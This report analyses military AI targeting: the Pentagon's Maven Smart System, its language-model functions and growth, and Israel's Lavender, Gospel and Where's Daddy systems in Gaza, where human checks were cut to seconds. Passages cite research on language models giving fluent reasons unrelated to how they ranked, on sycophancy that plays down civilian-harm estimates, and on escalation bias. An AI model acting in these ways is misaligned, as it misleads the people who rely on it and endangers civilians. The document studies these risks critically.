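If the pickup truck from the village track appears in one of those feeds, a computer vision model puts a yellow box around it, and the user can review and confirm the label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the next step in public in March 2026. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, and "magically, it becomes a detection". He says in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) that the detection then moves into a workflow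 in which staff prepare a course of action. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then choose one, order the strike and watch its effects through the surveillance feeds without leaving the system. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to do this.

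One screen therefore covers most of the eight tasks, plus the order itself. This is convenient and reduces copying errors. Under the older arrangement, though, one person found the truck and another matched a weapon to it on a different system, which unintentionally gave the second person a chance to ask what the first had seen. A single workflow removes that chance unless a commander restores it, for instance by requiring a second user to open the target from the original video.

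The word "validation" causes confusion because it can refer to two different checks. CSIS writes that users carry out "human validation of AI labeling", which means confirming that the object in the yellow box is, say, a rocket launcher. Validating a target is a much wider check, which also covers whether staff may lawfully attack it. A user could correctly confirm the label "pickup truck" in two seconds without learning anything about who is in it. If staff then treat the truck as a validated target because somebody validated its label, they have skipped the wider check without noticing. A demonstration video can't show whether particular units do this in practice.

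The demonstrations also don't make clear how civilian harm is estimated. CSIS reports that the system brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, but the criteria it names for comparing strike assets are operational ones: time, distance and fuel. The list is only illustrative, so there may be other criteria. Still, a ranking affects what people choose. If it orders aircraft by speed of arrival, a user in a hurry has a reason to pick the first one before anyone has compared the blast areas of the weapons on board.

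Stanley was promoting the system, so his video is weak evidence of how staff use it in war. One former senior defence official called it an "extended Palantir commercial" and told DefenseScoop that it didn't show the platform's full scope. The official also rejected some viewers' conclusion that AI was running the war with Iran. CSIS's praise for the system goes further than its evidence. It states that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the measure it presents as most striking compares output with staff numbers, which doesn't measure quality.

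Cukor's assurance is still literally true, since a person picks the target in the workflow that Stanley showed. Palantir says that its software does not decide to use lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a report by the Croatian news site tportal based on Reuters. But the assurance never covered the steps before and after selection, where software now finds the candidates and recommends what to hit them with.

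### Users, commands and money

Spending documents record the approvals for the next stage more clearly than the tasks. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, which moved the system from prototype to production, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. The first order was for $153 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the system was meant to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a particular function. One of the five was Transportation Command, so the system was already spreading beyond targeting. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026),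 and CSIS also counts NATO allies among the users.

The number of users grew faster than the number of commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave the two latest figures at a conference.

| Date | Users | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Harper |
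| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Harper |

The number doubled about every six months between the first two dates, the pace Palantir claims, and then took up to eight months to double again. Mazol attributed the latest growth partly to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and partly to demand from commands that had seen the system work.

These figures count users but don't show what each one does, which could be anything from ordering strikes to filing paperwork. The Marine Corps had about 5,500 users in one month of summer 2026, and among other things it replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The previous licence covered only selected units on a secret network. Since 1 October, a new licence has let Marine commands at every level give accounts to authorised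 staff. An anonymous source quoted by Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, expects it to give access to the unclassified and top secret versions too. A rising user count is therefore decent evidence that more of the armed forces' ordinary work now depends on the system, but poor evidence that AI is doing more targeting.

Contract ceilings also need careful reading, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, not what it has spent. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing expected demand. DefenseScoop treats this as an increase in the Maven Smart System's own contract. But according to CSIS, the ceiling that passed $1 billion that month belonged to Palantir's contract for the wider Maven programme, and the Pentagon added work on the Maven Smart System to that contract only in the autumn.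 If CSIS is right, the rise from $480 million overstates how much the system itself had grown.

For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That single-year request exceeds the ceiling it had set a year earlier for the whole period to 2029. CSIS cites $2.3 billion, but that figure also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform, and the two requests may overlap.

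Stanley now wants to extend the approach to supply, integrating logistics all the way back to procurement. At the September conference he said that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases", which he said the military was already good at. This expansion would be planned and announced in advance. He also described a less orderly process, in which the "operational community" takes what his office delivers and "reconstruct[s] it" to improve things. Users know the work, so they may well improve their own workflow, but such local changes can also produce drift.

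### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known measure of how much staff the Maven Smart System saves comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examined how the corps used the software. According to its main result, quoted by CSIS, the corps needed roughly 20 people to match the performance of Operation Iraqi Freedom's time-critical targeting cell, "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

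The corps achieved this in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, while the cell it was compared with had worked in a real war. Equipment on a training range may be camouflaged, but nobody there is trying to survive by hiding among civilians, and a wrong identification harms no one. The comparison, as CSIS quotes it, covers output and staffing, not how many of the targets were correct. No exercise on an empty range could show how many civilians a similar pace of strikes would have harmed. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* cites the same study's view that the manual process was "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". That is a reason to expect fewer errors with the software, especially copying errors, but it doesn't show how many errors either process produced.

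The two head counts may also cover different groups of people. One is the number of people "in" a targeting cell, while the other is the number from whom a cell "benefitted", which seems to include supporting staff. A similar count for the corps would have to include Palantir's engineers and the people who label images, maintain the vision models and keep the data feeds running. Drones, communications and other non-AI technology had also improved in the two decades between the cases. The corps could isolate Maven's contribution by running the same exercise twice with comparable teams, one of them without the software.

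These doubts reduce the ratio but don't eliminate the saving. Even if a fair count for the corps came to 200 people, it would still have needed only a tenth of the Iraq cell's staff. A saving of that size is plausible because so much of the older work was carrying information from one system to another.

It is less clear how much the smaller team can still check. The study, as quoted by Army Times, described the goal as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". Split equally among 20 people, that is 50 decisions per person per hour, or 72 seconds per decision without breaks. This pace was a goal, and a tactical decision need not be a strike. But a team working this fast could not watch several minutes of original video before each decision, so at least some checks would have to be done by software or dropped.

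### Why the expansion is hard to reverse

A headquarters organised around 20 people can't restore the old process just by switching the software off. It would also need hundreds of people who know procedures that nobody has practised for years. The comparison doesn't show that the Army cut any jobs, and Allen predicted in 2017 that analysts would move to more valuable work. But people who have moved are no longer available to do their old work. A commander under pressure to keep up the pace of operations would have to choose between keeping the software and carrying out fewer strikes.

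The single interface creates a second obstacle. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes Stanley as saying the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others. A commander who distrusted the ranked strike options could in principle turn off that function and keep the map, but changing one component can be slow in practice. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company whose language model the system used, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that on classified networks he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily". He was trying to replace one supplier with another, which is arguably simpler than returning a task to people.

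Training will make alternatives to Maven rarer. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes how the Army is adding the system to its training and education. This is good practice if soldiers will use it anyway, since poorly trained users are more likely to misread its output. In ten years, though, the Army may have majors who have never nominated a target any other way. Marine units that file their daily situation reports through Maven also need the system, even if they never use it for a strike.

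It also matters who owns the software. The Marine Corps' message describes the system as "government-owned, contractor-operated" and says the Defense Department owns the data. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", which suggests a subscription. If his description is closer to the contract, the Pentagon would keep its data when the subscription ended but might lose the software it uses to work with that data.

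On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the status "as permanent a position as a program can get". Feinberg said "stable funding and resourcing" would allow sustained development and give commanders the command and control they need to win wars. He also moved oversight of the system from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and future contracts to an existing Army agreement.

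Even people who worry about scope creep have reasons to support making Maven a programme of record. Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, and a separate budget line gives Congress a specific item to question or cut. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it wasn't a programme of record, and that it had grown so well because it had "very little structure". Her remarks suggest that the system spread to tens of thousands of users before the services had organised the training and doctrine that normally accompany a major system. Formal status could help them catch up, but it would also mean setting rules for tasks that staff already rely on, when refusing one is harder.

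A former senior defence official distinguished between a platform that gives commanders a shared picture and one that they use to command, "like doing targeting off of it", and called the two "fundamentally different things". The official described the second as a future possibility, but Stanley's demonstration that same spring ended with an order to strike, so the military had at least built the function while outsiders were still debating whether it should. The official also warned that making Maven the central platform for joint command would "lock them in for a decade". Neither side can easily say what would count as failure, because the wider effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons has no agreed measure of success. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide that effort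 and did not track progress toward concrete goals.

It is unclear whether the system became a programme of record. Feinberg's memo allowed officials to adjust the timetable if a transition task threatened delivery of the system to its users. In August 2026 a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", although it had by then appointed Army Col. Molly Solsbury as the system's programme director. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change only as something Feinberg had ordered. Reports that call "Maven" a programme of record may refer to the NGA's part of Project Maven, which gained that status in 2023, according to a Palantir press release. Vincent's article of 20 October, nearly three weeks after the deadline, explains the system's place in US command and control without calling it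 a programme of record. The Marine Corps' new licence nevertheless started on 1 October.

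## What language models added to targeting systems

Most of the tasks Project Maven gained after 2017 required somebody to build or connect new software. A large language model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained largely on text, can take on a new task as soon as a user types a request. It can summarise, answer questions and propose plans. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring one, Anthropic's Claude, to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's models later powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System.

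### Fixed labels and open requests

A vision model can apply only the labels its developers chose before training, such as the 38 classes of Maven's first algorithms. To add "ambulance", developers would have to collect and label pictures of ambulances, then retrain the model.

A fixed list also makes testing possible, because testers can take 500 images of rocket launchers and count how many the model finds. The NGA, which produces Maven's vision models, has a formal process for this. MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* reports that by 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. It used set criteria and a model card, a standard document that describes a model's purpose and performance. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a later campaign in which companies can have their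 vision models validated in 90 days.

A language model has no fixed list of tasks. The same text box accepts "Translate this intercept", "What has changed at this port since March?" and "Which of these ports should we hit first?", even if the model's developers anticipated none of them. Testing its translations doesn't show how well it ranks ports. Its scope therefore depends on use rather than design, and can widen without any change that an engineer or a contracting officer would notice.

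The difference between vision and language models is partly one of degree. A vision model comes with limits on what it can do, but people can put its labels to uses that its developers never intended, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's vision software as characterising objects as well as detecting them. With a language model, somebody has to decide on the limits, such as restricting the documents it draws on or replacing the text box with a button that only produces summaries.

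### The functions and the evidence for them

CSIS gives the fullest public description of the language tools in the Maven Smart System, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, the company's demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The documents are evidence of what Palantir offers, and the demonstrations are evidence that the tools can be made to work at least once, but neither shows how staff use them.

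| Function | What a user can do | Where the description comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in plain language | Ask about battlefield conditions or about detections | Palantir's 2023 demonstration and a 2026 blog post |
| Patterns in detections | Look for regularities over time across thousands of computer vision detections | A former official |
| Courses of action | Ask for options, then carry parts of a plan forward | The same official, and the 2023 demonstration |
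| Document analysis | Upload files to a tool called Maven Threads and ask about them | Palantir documents |
| Disclosure review | Look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies and process requests | Palantir documents |
| Building assistants | Set up assistants in Maven Agent Studio, or language-model functions in Maven Logic, without writing code | Palantir documents |

The former official is Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until he left government in 2025. He had first-hand knowledge of the system, but CSIS's summary of what he told Manson covers what the models can do, not how often staff ask them to do it. The 2023 demonstration is even weaker evidence because it showed an invented scenario with functions that Palantir was still planning.

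Patterns are harder to check than single detections. An analyst can verify one detection by opening the image, but a finding that launchers leave a certain garage every Thursday rests on hundreds of detections. If the vision model missed the launchers on cloudy Mondays, the pattern may reflect the weather rather than their movements.

Disclosure review sounds the most clerical, and CSIS describes the existing process as notoriously slow and bureaucratic. Palantir's documents mention a policy library that uses a language model. The library is part of a portal that also automatically sends releasable products to allied networks. The documents don't make clear whether the model only finds the relevant rule or also helps decide that a product meets it. A mistaken release can't be undone once an ally has read the intelligence.

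The tools for building assistants widen scope the most, since each assistant is a new task a user has defined. There is no public count of assistants for Maven, but there is one for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's separate portal for general AI tools. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the portal had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents and had 1.2 million users, and that more than 30,000 people had received training, or about one for every 40 users. Reviewing each agent for an hour would take one person about 30 working years.

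Some of these agents give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", and Stanley presented them as a replacement for static manuals. Unlike a manual, which has an edition number and reads the same for everyone, an agent may give two officers different advice on the same case if they phrase the question differently.

Reports from the Iran war give more detail about which models were present than about what they did. The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to "gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess battle damage", which could describe vision models as well as language models. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on, because the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate language models. It also says, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, that Claude did not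 directly recommend targets but served as a sophisticated interface that helped other modules work together.

Maven's other modules predate Claude, so Maven could run without it, but this doesn't establish how much staff relied on Claude once they had it. An interface can also shape a choice without recommending anything. If a user asks which launchers could fire tonight, and the model lists only five of the nine that other modules found, the user will choose among those five.

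It isn't clear which model was running. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports a court filing in which Stanley called the munitions dropped on 2,000 targets in the first four days a testament to the efficiency made possible by a government version of Elon Musk's Grok. The government filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies Musk's data centres, so it had a reason to stress Grok's military value. Yet CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered the system's language functions "to date", and Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Pentagon's letter that led the Marine Corps to drop Claude from Maven reached Anthropic only on 4 March, just after those four days. Both models may have been in use. In the passages quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*,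 Stanley credits the Maven Smart System with enabling the strikes and Grok with making operations more efficient, but does not specify what Grok did.

### From a summary to a nomination

In the following invented case, each step uses a kind of function in the table. An analyst has 40 reports on a warehouse near a port and asks a model for a one-page summary. The model has to leave out most of the material, so its summary depends on a judgement about relevance. Suppose 12 reports mention trucks unloading at night, and one report from two years ago notes that a food charity rents half the building. A summary could lead with the trucks and omit the charity without containing a false sentence. The analyst can still catch the omission, because she has the 40 reports and could read them in an afternoon. If the system saves her request, the reports and the summary, there is a good record of this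 step.

The summary is useful, so the analyst gets one for each of 11 other sites and then types, "Rank these 12 by how likely they are to hold rockets." The ranking depends on what counts as a sign of rockets and on how a site with 40 reports is compared with one that has three. The warehouse may come first simply because surveillance aircraft often pass over the port. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but a colleague could ask what criteria he had used. The model will also produce a fluent reason if asked, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the order. The list doesn't show how close first place was to fifth, and different wording might have produced a different order.

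Her last request is "Draft a nomination for number one." A nomination has to explain what the target is and why it matters to the enemy, so "trucks unload at night" becomes "probable rocket storage", and a later editor may well cut "probable" from the title. The software has now helped to choose a target and to make the case for attacking it, although nobody assigned it either job and the analyst thought she was saving herself some typing. The record looks better on paper, with an official form that has her name on it and lists 40 reports as sources, including report 31, which mentions the charity. But the conversation that produced the ranking may sit in a separate log, and a validator who receives the form has no reason to look for it.

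All this might take ten minutes. With separate fixed tools, an engineer would have had to connect the summaries to a ranking algorithm and the ranking to the nomination form, and someone might have asked whether they should be connected.

An analyst who types a request for a ranking leaves a record of when the task grew, and an auditor could search the logs for words such as "rank" and "nominate". A validator who begins to trust a label without checking it leaves no such record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve logs and readable reasoning traces from decision support systems. They also suggest requiring those traces to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Neither CSIS nor Stanley's testimony describes what records the Maven Smart System keeps.

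### Scope that nobody has defined

In 2025 CSET, the Georgetown centre that later published *Beyond Targeting*, listed "flexible or unclearly scoped systems" among the risks of AI decision support for commanders. It accepted that flexibility can be useful, but warned that flexible systems without well-defined use cases or guardrails can confuse operators and lead to misuse. It also warned that language models can produce confidently worded errors and fabricated justifications, and can make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

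The same analysis distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. Where a missile will land can be calculated from physics, but what an enemy will do remains uncertain however much data is collected. A language model may answer both questions in equally confident prose, and Batir lists helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent among its uses.

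CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. It also recommends training for operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification for units. An officer responsible for AI would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. These measures would help when a tool moves to a new theatre. They would do less in the warehouse case, where a qualified analyst works at her usual desk at an authorised hour and changes only the question she asks. Unless the commander also specifies which tasks are permitted, the responsible officer has no breach to record. An order could allow summaries freely but require a person to write down the ranking criteria before anyone asks the system for a ranking.

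A year later, in a paper from the same centre, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treated flexibility as a defining feature of decision support systems. Their examples include users designing or redesigning workflows to suit the commander and the situation, perhaps to run steps in parallel. The two papers are compatible if somebody reviews each new workflow. Without a review, a busy staff might validate a target and choose the weapon at the same time to save an hour. By the time the validator objected, the strike would already have a weapon, an aircraft and people who had worked on it.

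There is little public evidence of how well language models do this work. CSIS and Stanley give no error rates for summaries, rankings or draft nominations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises, in which leading models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. That finding justifies caution about strategic advice but reveals little about how a model would rank 12 warehouses. They also list a more relevant failure, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their example is a system that plays down an estimate of civilian harm because an accurate one would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen sycophancy in experiments with leading models, but the memo describes it in military systems as plausible, not documented.

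The warehouse task would be easy to test. Testers could hide a mention of the charity in one of 40 reports, ask for the summary 100 times in different words, and count how many summaries mention the charity. They could then repeat this with requests that already call the building a rocket store, to see whether fewer summaries mention the charity. The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways described it as work still to be done.

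### A fivefold gain on top of a tenfold one

According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, in addition to the tenfold gain from computer vision. Manson has also given the figures as targets per day, rising from fewer than 100 to about 1,000 with computer vision and then to 5,000 with language models. By those figures, the gains multiply to at least fiftyfold.

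CSIS repeats the claim without explaining how it was measured. A "target" could be a detection, a nomination or an approved strike. It is also unclear whether the number of staff stayed the same, whether the figures come from exercises or operations, and whether they exclude targets that turned out to be wrong.

If speed means staff time per target, the fivefold figure implies that the models took over much of the work other than searching video. Suppose that computer vision had already cut the work on one target from 500 minutes to 50. A further fivefold gain would bring it down to 10, saving 40 minutes. Searching the video no longer takes much of the time by that stage, so most of the savings must come from reading, comparing, writing and checking. The official's figure doesn't show how much came from each.

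Wartime figures don't show how much language models added. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which it says is ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The official attributed the same tenfold gain to computer vision alone. Stanley's court filing gives about 2,000 targets for the first four days, which leaves roughly 1,000 for the last three, or about 330 a day. The pace of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and how many worthwhile targets are left, so a count of strikes is a poor measure of how fast staff can process targets.

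Other official claims differ widely. In his testimony, Stanley said that the Pentagon's data and targeting platforms had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". Cutting one day to one second is an 86,400-fold gain, while cutting one week to one hour is a 168-fold gain. He may have meant different steps, such as generating options and getting several headquarters to agree on them. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), the NGA's director claimed a "substantial" reduction in targeting times during exercises. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports his more modest but more specific claim that, with computer vision, analysts had sorted 40 per cent more imagery in a year. That figure measures the volume of images, not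 the time per target.

### "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

That director was Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the NGA until November 2025. A press account that September said he had forecast that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026, using language models. This sounds as if a language model would soon write assessments for commanders without an analyst.

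But Whitworth had already used the phrase in June 2025 to describe an existing template, which tells readers that AI produced the intelligence. In remarks on the website Station HYPO, he explained that people play no part in producing or sending out these products, and he suggested that they were already circulating at the highest levels of government. *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* (Jamison, 2025) also reported the new label, which applies to geospatial intelligence, the kind drawn from imagery and maps. Software could fill in such a template without a language model, for example by reporting 14 aircraft at an airfield, six more than the day before.

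In this narrow sense the forecast had come true before he made it. But no official appears to have confirmed that language models were composing intelligence for commanders by June 2026. Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp, told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that he expected the NGA's volume of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and he described analysts using computer vision to cope with it. At the end of May 2026 ISS Tracker still called vision models the backbone of systems such as Maven. Neither account rules out reports written by a language model, which could well be classified.

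The label is a sensible precaution, but it may not carry over to later documents. An analyst can upload ten NGA products to a tool such as Maven Threads and ask for a summary. Even if seven of the ten are labeled, the summary won't be unless somebody has set up the tool to add the label. A validator who later finds both the summary and one of the NGA products supporting a nomination may count them as two sources.

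## Target lists and reduced checks in Gaza

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that about two weeks after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the army let staff act on a program's list of suspected militants after a check that could take 20 seconds. An analyst who asks a language model for a ranking leaves a record of the new task, but the change the officers describe needed no new task or software. The Israel Defense Forces maintain that analysts examine every target independently, but have not published records that would show who is right.

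### Three systems and the steps that follow

Much of the public account comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian online magazine, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) covers the Gospel, a system that suggests structures to attack. *Lavender* (April 2024) covers a system that scores individuals and another, Where's Daddy, that tracks them to their homes.

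| System | Inputs | Output | Next step, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Intelligence from many datasets | Suggested structures, including family homes | An analyst reviews the structure as a possible target |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and records of known militants | A score from 1 to 100 for almost every resident | Officers set a threshold, and people above it become potential targets |
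| Where's Daddy | Names from target lists, and phone locations | An alert when a listed person comes home | An officer marks the house for bombing |

The IDF first used the Gospel in operations in 2021, before the war, according to its web page about its data tools (IDF, 2024). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had sometimes created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". He was comparing a slow year with a day of war, and some of the gain may also be due to the hundreds of officers and soldiers in a targets division the army set up in 2019.

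Strike totals collected by +972 Magazine average about 188 targets a day in 2012, 136 in 2021 and 429 in the first 35 days of the 2023 war. The army struck fewer targets a day in 2021, when it was using the Gospel, than in 2012, so the software alone can't explain the later increase. Policy on what to strike had also changed. But a shortage of targets used to limit such campaigns, and intelligence sources said the air force had run out of militarily valuable ones after 10 days in 2021. By 2023, according to a senior officer, the army could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

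A source from the targets division said that its staff worked from a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked at each of the Gospel's targets before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it.

Lavender scores people by how closely they resemble known militants. In a 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, which is called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give a model records of known militants and of many people whose status is unconfirmed. The model looks for features that the known militants share and rates everyone else by those features. A book by the unit's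 commander gives examples of such features, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phone or address. People in a bombed territory change phones and addresses for reasons unrelated to Hamas.

Officers decide what score makes someone a target. Suppose a civil defence worker scores 82 and the threshold is 85, so he isn't a target. If officers lower the threshold to 80 the next day, he becomes one, although neither he nor the software has changed. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, because superiors "really shouted at us" for more.

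Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool with the same function as Where's Daddy, but did not confirm further technical details. It also warned that phone location data is too imprecise to place a particular person in a building. An alert therefore shows only that a phone has probably reached the target's home.

The use of this tool also widened. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had taken part in the attack of 7 October. One source said they later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Another source added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He describes a clear example of drift, whereas the change to Lavender's role was, by the officers' account, an authorised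 expansion.

### The approval to rely on Lavender

Before the war, the army used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was senior, find his house and phone, and work out when he was home. This was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October, according to +972 Magazine, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. This covered tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never tracked.

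The magazine's account relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with these tools. They said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. The check found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. From then on, the officers said, they were to treat Lavender's selection of a person much like an order, without having to find out why it had chosen that person or look at the raw intelligence.

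The only check that remained for junior suspects was whether the person was a man, which staff often judged by listening to a voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so if Lavender had marked a woman, it had presumably made a mistake. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, at 20 seconds each, and contributed "zero added value as a human" beyond his formal approval. Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian harm.

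The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of his own routine, though other sources agreed that confirming the target's sex was the only check on the identification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) made the claim more general, reporting that reviews were often "as brief as" 20 seconds. The figure of 37,000 marked people has broader support, since four of the officers gave it. B. called it a peak and said the number kept changing with the threshold. It counts potential targets, not people whom Israel attacked. Fortune (2024) noted that all the sources are unnamed and that it could not verify their claims.

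At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,200 hours, or eight working days for 100 analysts. The old process would have been far slower: if it took one analyst a full day per name, the same 100 people would have needed more than a year. A shortage of staff could therefore explain why the army gave up full investigations of junior suspects, but it explains the 20-second checks less well, since one person could do 90 of them in half an hour.

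One argument sources gave for the new procedure was that war left no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept a margin of error. The other came from B., who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His worry about grieving analysts is reasonable, but the investigation gives no error rate for human analysts working on similar junior suspects, so it can't show whether the machine did better. B. also considers only the machine or an angry soldier, when the army could have used the machine and had an analyst from outside the unit review the evidence.

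A more basic problem with using a sample in place of individual checks is that it can show roughly how many names on a list are wrong, but not which ones. If 10 per cent are wrong and staff stop examining each case, the list keeps nearly all of its errors. The check on sex would remove some of them, but not the ones that B. said were most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

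The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One, E., said it took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But other sources said the approval to drop the fuller checks came about two weeks into the war. If both accounts are right, much of the bombing happened before then. Another source said the tracking list did not expand to everyone Lavender had marked until ground troops entered Gaza, which fits a longer period of bombing. Sources said that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes.

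### What a 10 per cent error rate leaves open

A 10 per cent error rate applied to 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. But the error rate comes from a sample and 37,000 was the list's peak size, so combining them may not be valid. The investigation does not give the number of names on the list when staff took the sample.

The sample size, several hundred names, is enough to leave some uncertainty. If 30 names in a sample of 300 were wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

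Changes to the threshold could matter more. When officers lower it, the people Lavender adds resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them are likely to be mistakes. For example, if a list of 20,000 names were 90 per cent right when staff tested it, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names of which only 70 per cent were right, the full list would contain 7,100 errors. That is nearly twice the 3,700 expected from a 10 per cent error rate. Only a new test at each threshold would reveal this. The investigation mentions only one sample, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reported no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

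It is also unclear who counted as a correct match. +972 Magazine first says the test was whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but later writes that the 10 per cent wrongly identified were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. B. said Lavender brought up many such people when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers as examples of operatives.

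Suppose 90 of every 100 sampled people had some tie to Hamas, but 10 of those 90 were civil servants who did not fight. The sample would still show 90 per cent accuracy, but the share wrongly marked as fighters would be 20 per cent, or 7,400 people on the peak list. Under the IDF's published definition, a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or participate directly in hostilities, so affiliation with Hamas would not be enough on its own.

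In 2023 Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. If 90 per cent of the peak list was right, it contained 33,300 militants. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, which could account for the difference, and both figures are rough. Still, a list with more names than Hamas was thought to have members would have needed another accuracy check.

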